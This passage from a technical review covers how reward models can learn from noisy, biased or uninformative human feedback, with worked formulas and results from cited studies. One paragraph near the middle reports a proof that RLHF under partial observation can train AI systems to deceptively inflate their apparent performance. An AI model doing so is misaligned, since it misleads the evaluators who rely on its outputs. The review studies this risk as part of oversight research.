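Suppose an annotator is right 80% of the time. If the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 90%, Bayes' rule makes the label 97% likely to be correct. If the model gives it 10%, the label is 31% likely to be correct. The model's own predictions therefore affect which labels it learns from, so an early mistake can reinforce itself. *RE-PO* is also designed to learn a single shared preference, so, like the models with one β per person, it penalises people who sincerely hold minority preferences along with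 careless raters.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* combines annotator reliability with the level of agreement on each pair, and prioritizes pairs with strong consensus. This works against random errors, which annotators rarely share. However, if all the annotators prefer a confident but false answer, that mislabelled pair gets the highest priority.

Discarding unreliable sources can also waste information. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) shows that a judge who is right 30% of the time is as informative as one who is right 70% of the time, because the system can reverse the first judge's votes. On a benchmark with 174 reward models as judges, keeping all of them gave a lower log loss (0.006) than keeping only the five most accurate (0.013). But calibrating the judges required correct answers for half of the test items. Before calibration, keeping only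 the top five raised accuracy on another benchmark by about five percentage points, so filtering is more reasonable when no correct answers are available.

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) argue for improving the training examples themselves in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. They simulated unreliable supervision using small language models and people working under time limits.

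### A reliability weight for each comparison

None of these methods is designed for a bias that most raters share. One response is to give each comparison its own β. In *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) adjust the Bradley–Terry model for how reliably they expect an annotator's answer to reflect the annotator's real preference. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

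*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham et al., 2026) makes β depend on which answer the person chose. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability *D* that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The formula is

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-k(\theta-D)\big)}$$

where θ is the threshold at which β equals 0.5 and *k* sets how sharply it changes. In the larger experiment, *k* was 30 and θ was 0.40. A choice with *D* = 0.3 then gets a β of 0.95, and one with *D* = 0.5 gets 0.05, so the formula works almost like a filter. The reward model minimises −log σ(β*m*).

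Suppose one person picks the correct answer to a question and three pick a tempting wrong one. With β fixed at 1, the best fit puts the wrong answer 1.1 units ahead. Any other fixed β only rescales this lead. If β is 0.95 for the correct choice and 0.05 for each wrong one, the correct answer comes out 2.5 units ahead. The correct answer can overcome this three-to-one majority only if β for the correct choice is more than three times β for the wrong ones.

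Horter and colleagues used two datasets of questions designed to provoke cognitive biases:

- **BRU** has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. Only 21 were in the test set.
- **CogBias** has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases, after the researchers removed stereotyping. The test set had 2,900.

They reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased answer, then simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model. The baselines used the same data with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, or chosen at random. The results are percentages of correct answers:

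| Dataset | Before training | Fixed or random β | β from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogBias | 42.4% | About 1.7% | 67.6% |
| BRU | About 41% | About 9–10% | 49.2% |

On BRU, the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant. The improvement over the baselines was significant on both datasets. Horter and colleagues also varied the share of biased labels in CogBias:

| Biased labels per correct label | β = 1 | β from the judge |
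|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a different base model, Qwen3-8B, training raised accuracy from 45.8% to 60.0%. Training on CogBias with the adjusted β did not significantly change performance on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The model trained on BRU also improved on CogBias questions about anchoring, from 37.7% to 44.3%.

Another test on BRU compared ways of setting β. When β depended only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias, accuracy was 9.4%, no better than with a fixed β. When β depended only on the chosen answer, accuracy was 54.6%. This appears to be the same method that scored 49.2% in the main test, but with only 21 questions, such a difference means little. A weight based on the question gives the correct choice and the three wrong ones the same β, so the majority still determines the result. Weighting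 comparisons by difficulty therefore cannot correct an error that most raters make.

### What the judge contributes

In these experiments, the judge supplied much of the information that normally comes from people's choices. Every pair had one correct and one biased answer, so asking the judge which answer was more biased amounted to asking which was wrong. The judge was right 98% of the time on BRU and 82% on CogBias. Horter and colleagues did not compare their method with training directly on the judge's verdicts, so it is unclear what the human labels added.

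The judge also needed correct labels. For CogBias, the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias, 580 in all, to find the biases on which the judge tended to pick the wrong answer, and reversed its scores for those. They chose *k* and θ on validation data with known answers. This takes modest effort for 29 known biases, but a designer can't calibrate the judge for a bias that nobody has identified.

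The results depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. They improved by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-β baseline on all 21 bias types where the judge's accuracy exceeded 85%, but by at most one point on the four where it was below 55%. Horter and colleagues also added noise to the judge's scores and found that the adjusted weights did more good than harm even at an accuracy of 57%. However, they recalculated β without retraining the models, and a small advantage in the weights would not overcome a three-to-one majority.

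These labels were simulated, whereas real annotators often compare responses where neither is correct or incorrect. If someone prefers a gentle reply to a blunt one, a judge might mistake that preference for a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the judge supplies the normative assumption about which choices count as mistakes.

Judges also have biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of four automated judges favoured answers of a certain length, and warns that overall accuracy can hide such differences between judges. Using several judges helps only if the system allows for their differences. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that more data can make the results "more confidently wrong" if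 the system treats unequal judges alike.

Simpler reliability signals also appear to add little on real data. Li tried weighting comparisons in six preference datasets by signals such as the rater's English proficiency, fatigue and consistency. The best signal made no meaningful difference to the fit on four datasets and worsened it on the other two. This doesn't rule out a benefit for the trained model, because the test votes may share the bias of the training votes.

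### Matching the method to the error

The losses that assume a fixed flip rate address random errors. A flip rate that varies by pair also handles errors that cluster in certain kinds of question. Correcting a directional error, such as favouring the more confident answer, requires a weight that depends on which answer the person chose, as well as information beyond the votes.

If no annotator noticed a difference, none of the methods can recover it from the labels. If nobody spots the dangerous drug dose in the earlier example, the votes split evenly, and random flips, smoothing and the correction all keep the split even. The votes would look the same if the dangerous dose were in the other answer. A judge that recognises the dose can break the tie by adding information that the labels lack.

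Some robust methods can remove a difference that only a few raters noticed. If 10% of raters spot the dangerous dose and the rest choose at random, the safe answer gets 55% of the votes. Worst-case training at ρ = 0.1 turns this majority into a tie, and weighting by consensus gives the pair little influence.

A reward model that can't detect such errors also gives a language model an incentive to produce them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that when evaluators see only part of what happened, RLHF is guaranteed under certain conditions to produce systems that deceptively inflate their apparent performance. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes modelling evaluators' mistaken beliefs and works out when their feedback would still be ambiguous.

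| Likely problem | Method to try | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair, error rate unknown | Label smoothing | A rough guess at ε | It shrinks real differences |
| Random flips at one rate | Flip likelihood, or the correction with limited margins | An independent estimate of ε | The rate is wrong or varies by pair |
| More flips on some kinds of pair | A flip rate that varies by pair | Features that predict errors, and some checked labels | It reverses sincere choices |
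| Uncertain vote shares | Worst-case training | Several votes per pair | It turns narrow majorities into ties |
| A bias that most raters share | β based on the chosen answer | A judge tested on that bias | The judge's preferences replace people's |
| A difference that nobody noticed | None of these | New evidence, from better-informed raters or direct checks | Training hides the gap |

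## Choosing questions that people answer reliably

Training methods can't recover information that people's answers never contained, but a designer who is still collecting feedback can ask for feedback that people can give reliably. The risk is asking only questions that are easy because the system could already predict the answers, which would add little information.

### Demonstrations or comparisons?

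Ghosal and colleagues rate a question by its expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in the posterior's entropy from the answer. They compared the most informative demonstration, comparison and stop request for people with the same β on all three. Demonstrations gave the most information when β was high, but comparisons gave more when β was low.

Larian and colleagues found that a few demonstrations narrow down the reward function faster than a few comparisons, but they assumed a teacher who never makes mistakes. A noisy teacher who can demonstrate any behavior will often demonstrate one that reveals little about the reward function.

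Ghosal and colleagues explain the reversal with a toy model. A person cares about one of *N* features of a path and wants either more or less of it, which gives 2*N* possible reward functions. Each feature has one extreme option and *K* mild options in each direction. For the feature the person cares about, an extreme option is worth $R_1$ in the direction they want and $-R_1$ in the other, while a mild option is worth $R_2$ or $-R_2$. Options that concern any other feature are worth $R_3$, where $R_1 > R_2 > R_3 > 0$.

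A demonstrator can pick any option. In a comparison, the system shows only the two extreme options for one feature, so the person can't pick a mild one. But if the person doesn't care about that feature, they choose between the two at random.

With two features, ten mild options in each direction and values of 2, 1 and 0.5, the system starts with 2 bits of uncertainty and expects to learn the following:

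| β | From a demonstration | From a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 1 | 0.30 bits | 0.44 bits |
| 2 | 0.82 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 5 | 1.93 bits | 0.50 bits |

The demonstrator picks an extreme option only 10% of the time at β = 0.5, because there are ten times as many mild ones, but 93% of the time at β = 5. The comparison never yields more than half a bit, since it has an even chance of being about the wrong feature. With only one feature, the comparison can't be about the wrong one, and it is more informative at every β.

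Using the same β for both kinds of feedback probably overstates how informative demonstrations are, since β fell as the number of options grew in the experiments on sums and lines. People may also misjudge what their actions will do. Ghosal and colleagues note that this distorts a demonstration but need not affect a comparison of two finished paths. They do not account for how long each answer takes. If a demonstration takes ten times as long as a comparison, the designer should compare information per minute.

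### When the assumed β is wrong

If people are more reliable at one kind of feedback than another, a wrong β can make the system ask for the wrong kind and then misinterpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues separated these effects in simulation by giving the system the correct β for choosing questions, for interpreting answers, for both or for neither.

| True β | Assumed β | Where the correct β mattered most |
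|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations 0.1, stops 1, comparisons 10 | 1 for all | Choosing questions |
| Demonstrations 1, comparisons 0.5, stops 0.1 | 10 for all | Interpreting answers |
| Highest for comparisons | Too high for all | Both |

In the first case, a system that assumes β = 1 has no reason to avoid demonstrations from someone who demonstrates almost at random. Once it asks for comparisons instead, interpreting them with β = 1 only underestimates the person's reliability, which does little harm. In the second case, the system mostly asks for demonstrations even with the wrong β, and these are the person's most reliable feedback. The harm comes from treating them as ten times more reliable than they are.

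The researchers also let the system choose between the demonstrations and comparisons from their seven participants. Fitting β reduced regret compared with the default of 1 (*p* = 0.0001), and the benefit was particularly large here. But the study deliberately made demonstrations hard and comparisons easy, so the gain is likely to be smaller when people are about equally good at both. The result is still evidence against the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons regardless of who is teaching.

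### Pairs that people can tell apart

After choosing comparisons, the system has to decide which pairs to show. Each answer gives at most one bit, as *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) notes. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use the information-gain rule, which picks the pair *Q* with the highest value of

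$$H(y\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(y\mid\theta,Q)\big]$$

Here *y* is the answer, θ stands for the parameters of the reward function, and *H* is entropy. The first term is the system's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the system knew the reward function, because the person's choices are noisy. If the person would be guessing between the two options in a pair, the terms cancel and the pair scores zero.

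With neural networks, a more common rule is to train several reward models and pick the pair on which they disagree most about which option is better. Suppose half the models put option A ahead by 0.1 and half put B ahead by 0.1. Disagreement is then at its maximum, but at β = 1 the answer provides only 0.002 bits of information. If the gap were 3 instead of 0.1, disagreement would be the same, but the answer would provide 0.72 bits.

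*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that pairs chosen by disagreement often looked identical to the people judging them. The study added a "skip" button and chose more of the pairs at random. *DAPPER* (2025) measured the problem by asking people which of two robot behaviours was closer to a stated target. For the most similar pairs, people said they couldn't tell in about 60% of cases. When they gave an answer, it was right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right for pairs that differed by more than 0.3 on the paper's scale. Letting people decline therefore removed many guesses, but not all.

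The information-gain rule can misjudge a question because it relies on the assumed β. In the example with a gap of 3, if the difference is hard to see and β for that pair is really 0.1, the answer provides 0.016 bits instead of the predicted 0.72. *SPEAR* (2026) addresses this by multiplying a pair's information by a prediction of whether the labeller can tell the options apart. Its labeller is a vision-language model that often abstains, but a designer could train the same kind of predictor on which questions people skip.

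Such a filter also removes pairs with important differences that raters can't see. If raters can't tell a correct drug dose from a dangerous one, the system will learn to skip questions about doses. Before discarding a skipped pair, the designer should send it to someone better informed or show raters the evidence they lack.

### Asking which pair is easier

In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use distinguishability queries, which show a person two pairs of trajectories. The person says which pair's trajectories are easier to tell apart, then gives a preference for that pair only.

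An ordinary comparison gives only the order of two options. If the person finds A and B easier to tell apart than C and D, the system also learns that the gap between A and B is probably larger. Feng and colleagues report faster learning from less data on standard benchmarks, particularly in classical control tasks, where the strength of preferences matters most. They also expect the queries to be less tiring, although a person must look at four trajectories before answering.

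An easier choice doesn't always reflect a stronger preference. In Shubatt and Yang's phone-plan example, the smaller saving is easier to spot than the larger one, so the system would probably rank them the wrong way round. These queries are therefore safest when the four options differ in similar ways, such as four attempts at the same movement.

### Proposals that are small enough to check

Assistants that suggest edits to code or text also collect feedback, because the user accepts or rejects each suggestion. A user may reject a good rewrite of a whole program simply because checking it would take all afternoon. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, include this cost in the choice model:

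$$P(\text{accept})=\sigma\big(\kappa\,[\Delta V-\rho\,g(d)]\big)$$

Here, Δ*V* is the improvement in value to the user, and *d* is how far the proposal departs from the current version. The function *g* converts this distance into a burden, ρ sets how much the burden deters the user, and κ has the same role as β. If ρ is zero, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model applied to the new and old versions.

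A system that leaves out the burden will infer that the rejected rewrite would have made things worse. Under the model, the user's answer depends almost entirely on value when *d* is small, so it may help to split the rewrite into patches.

To learn how much checking a user will tolerate, however, the assistant has to propose something larger. The information that one answer gives about ρ is

$$\kappa^2 g(d)^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

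where *p* is the probability of acceptance. The last two factors are largest at *p* = 50%, but $g(d)^2$ is still growing there, so Zhu and colleagues prove that the most informative proposal is one the user will probably reject. In their example, κ = 1, ρ = 0.5, the burden is *d*² and the improvement is *d*. The user is equally likely to accept or reject at a distance of 2. The most informative distance is about 3, where the user accepts only 17% of the time but the answer gives three times as much information.

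Their planner looks two steps ahead and weighs the value of a proposal against the information the answer would provide. In simulations where the effort of checking was the main obstacle, it outperformed planners that ignored that effort or looked only one step ahead. The researchers have not tested it on people, who may lose patience with proposals that the assistant expects them to reject.

### Response times and gaze

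People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. A designer can record response times without asking anyone to do extra work.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), an early method for this, uses a diffusion model from psychology. Evidence for one option or the other builds up noisily, at an average rate equal to the gap in reward, Δ, until it reaches a threshold *a* in favour of one of them. For a positive Δ, the probability of choosing the better option and the average decision time are

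$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2a\Delta}},\qquad \mathbb{E}[t]=\frac{a}{\Delta}\tanh(a\Delta)$$

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2*a*. A more cautious person has a larger *a*, and is therefore slower and more accurate. Suppose *a* = 1. For gaps of 2 and 4, the person picks the better option 98.2% and 99.97% of the time, so it would take many answers to tell the two gaps apart from choices alone. But the average decision times are 0.48 and 0.25, almost a factor of two apart.

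The method counts a choice of one option as +1 and the other as −1, then divides the average choice by the average response time. Under the diffusion model, this ratio equals Δ/*a*. In simulations based on three real datasets, using response times helped the system identify the best option with fewer errors in the same interaction time. The benefit came from questions where people had strong preferences, since response times added little when preferences were weak.

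Xing measured how much information response times carry in the experiment with tilted bars. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target, and 1.4 seconds when the gap in closeness was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about the gap including its direction, but only 0.0001 bits about its size alone. A single response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, which is far more but still very little.

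Xing argues that response times could distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that people have trouble seeing. The experiment doesn't show this, because it varied the size of the difference but not how hard it was to see. In the diffusion model, small differences and hidden ones would both slow the build-up of evidence, producing slow, evenly split answers. A rater who skims two chatbot answers and misses a wrong dose in one of them might even respond quickly.

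Response times also vary between people for reasons unrelated to preference, such as reading speed. *ResponseRank* (2025) therefore uses only the order of response times within a group of similar answers, such as those from one annotator. It treats an annotator's faster answers as signs of stronger preferences than their slower ones, without assuming a formula that links response time to reward.

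Gaze is similarly ambiguous. For a given difference in quality, each extra second that people spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one full step in quality. Xing cautions that people may look longer at an option because they are already leaning towards it. Gaze is more useful for checking whether a rater looked at the relevant part of an answer at all.

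### Decisions without an obvious answer

Easy questions can fail to reveal the preferences that matter most. Every competent doctor treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack and sends home one who certainly isn't, so these decisions don't show how the doctor weighs a missed heart attack against unnecessary treatment. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove that decisions in uncertain cases can reveal this tradeoff.

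Inverse decision theory is the problem of inferring from someone's decisions how bad they consider each kind of error. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may be having a heart attack. Let *c* be the loss from treating someone who doesn't need it and 1 − *c* the loss from failing to treat someone who does. If *q* is the probability that the patient is having a heart attack, the best rule is to treat whenever *q* ≥ *c*. An observer can therefore find *c* from the probability at which the doctor starts to treat.

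To find *c* to within ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ, it is enough to observe

$$m\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how common cases are on both sides of the threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, $p_c$ is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find *c* to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number is 738. If every case is certain, no number of decisions will do.

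The result also covers some people who decide badly. Suppose a rushed doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, but uses them as well as possible. An observer who knows this can calculate *q* from those two measurements alone and look for the threshold as before, with the same bound on the number of decisions. Laidlaw and Russell describe this as a restricted choice set, since the doctor chooses among only some of the possible rules. If the observer doesn't know which measurements the doctor ignores, the bound grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the proof requires a further technical condition on how the possible rules relate to one another.

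These guarantees hold only if the observer knows the true probabilities and the doctor minimises expected cost among the rules the doctor considers. They also don't allow for accidental errors. If the doctor treats an obviously healthy patient by mistake even once, no sensible threshold fits all the decisions, so a practical version would need a noise term.

A designer who can choose the cases needs far fewer of them. If each question halves the remaining range, four error-free answers locate *c* to within 0.05. However, a single early mistake would send the search into the wrong half. Repeating the early questions guards against such mistakes, but it doesn't address Laidlaw and Russell's warning that people may answer described cases differently from how they act in real ones.

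### Training people to fit the model

All the measures so far adapt the questions to people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make people's answers fit the model the system assumes. Participants learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a grid, then compared short clips of a vehicle. The researchers tried to steer them towards judging clips by either total reward or regret, the two models Knox and colleagues had compared earlier.

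| Method | Effect on fit to the intended model |
|---|---|
| Showing each clip's total reward or regret | Better for both models (*p* < 0.01) |
| Teaching people to calculate it | Better for both models (*p* < 0.01) |
| Teaching it in one game, then testing in another | Better for total reward (*p* < 0.01), no significant change for regret |
| Changing only the wording of the question | Better for both, but significant only for some models and settings |

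Showing people the numbers is impractical outside an experiment, because it requires already knowing the reward function. Teaching is practical, but the failure with regret in the second game suggests that it can be too demanding. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, and participants taught to use regret in that game did report more trouble concentrating than those taught to use total reward.

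A better fit to the assumed model did not always give a better reward function. Reward functions inferred from people trained in regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those inferred from untrained people. Those inferred from people trained in total reward did comparatively poorly, even though these people's answers fitted the model better.

The main objection is that training may change what people express. In the earlier example of two clips with equal total reward, someone trained to count only that reward would no longer prefer the clip that moves towards the goal, and the system would lose the evidence that the person wants to reach the goal.

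Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change only how people turn their reward function into answers, not the reward function itself. Their experiments can't test whether people's own values would stay unchanged, because the researchers supplied the reward function. The researchers also cite evidence that annotators sometimes override their own judgements when they believe their answers will train a system. Training that explains what the system will do with the answers could encourage this.

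### What to try first

It makes sense to begin with measures that are cheap and unlikely to change what people express.

1. **Improve the interface.** Let people skip a pair or call it a tie, and show them the evidence they need. Review the skipped pairs for hidden differences.
2. **Choose the kind of feedback.** Measure β for each kind on tasks with a known reward, and compare the expected information per minute. If calibration is impossible, favour comparisons for people who find the task hard to perform.
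3. **Choose the pairs.** Use information gain with the measured β instead of disagreement, and lower β for the sorts of pair that people often skip. Keep some randomly chosen pairs to check the system's predictions.
4. **Record response times from the start.** They cost nothing to collect and are impossible to recover later. Use them only to rank answers from the same person, and only if they improve predictions on new questions.
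5. **Add special questions if the sizes of rewards matter.** Distinguishability queries suit options that differ in similar ways, while uncertain cases suit trade-offs between two kinds of mistake. For an assistant that proposes edits, smaller proposals should come before either.
6. **Train annotators last.** Start with the wording of the question. Have an untrained group answer some of the same questions, and if the majorities differ, find out why before using the trained group's answers.
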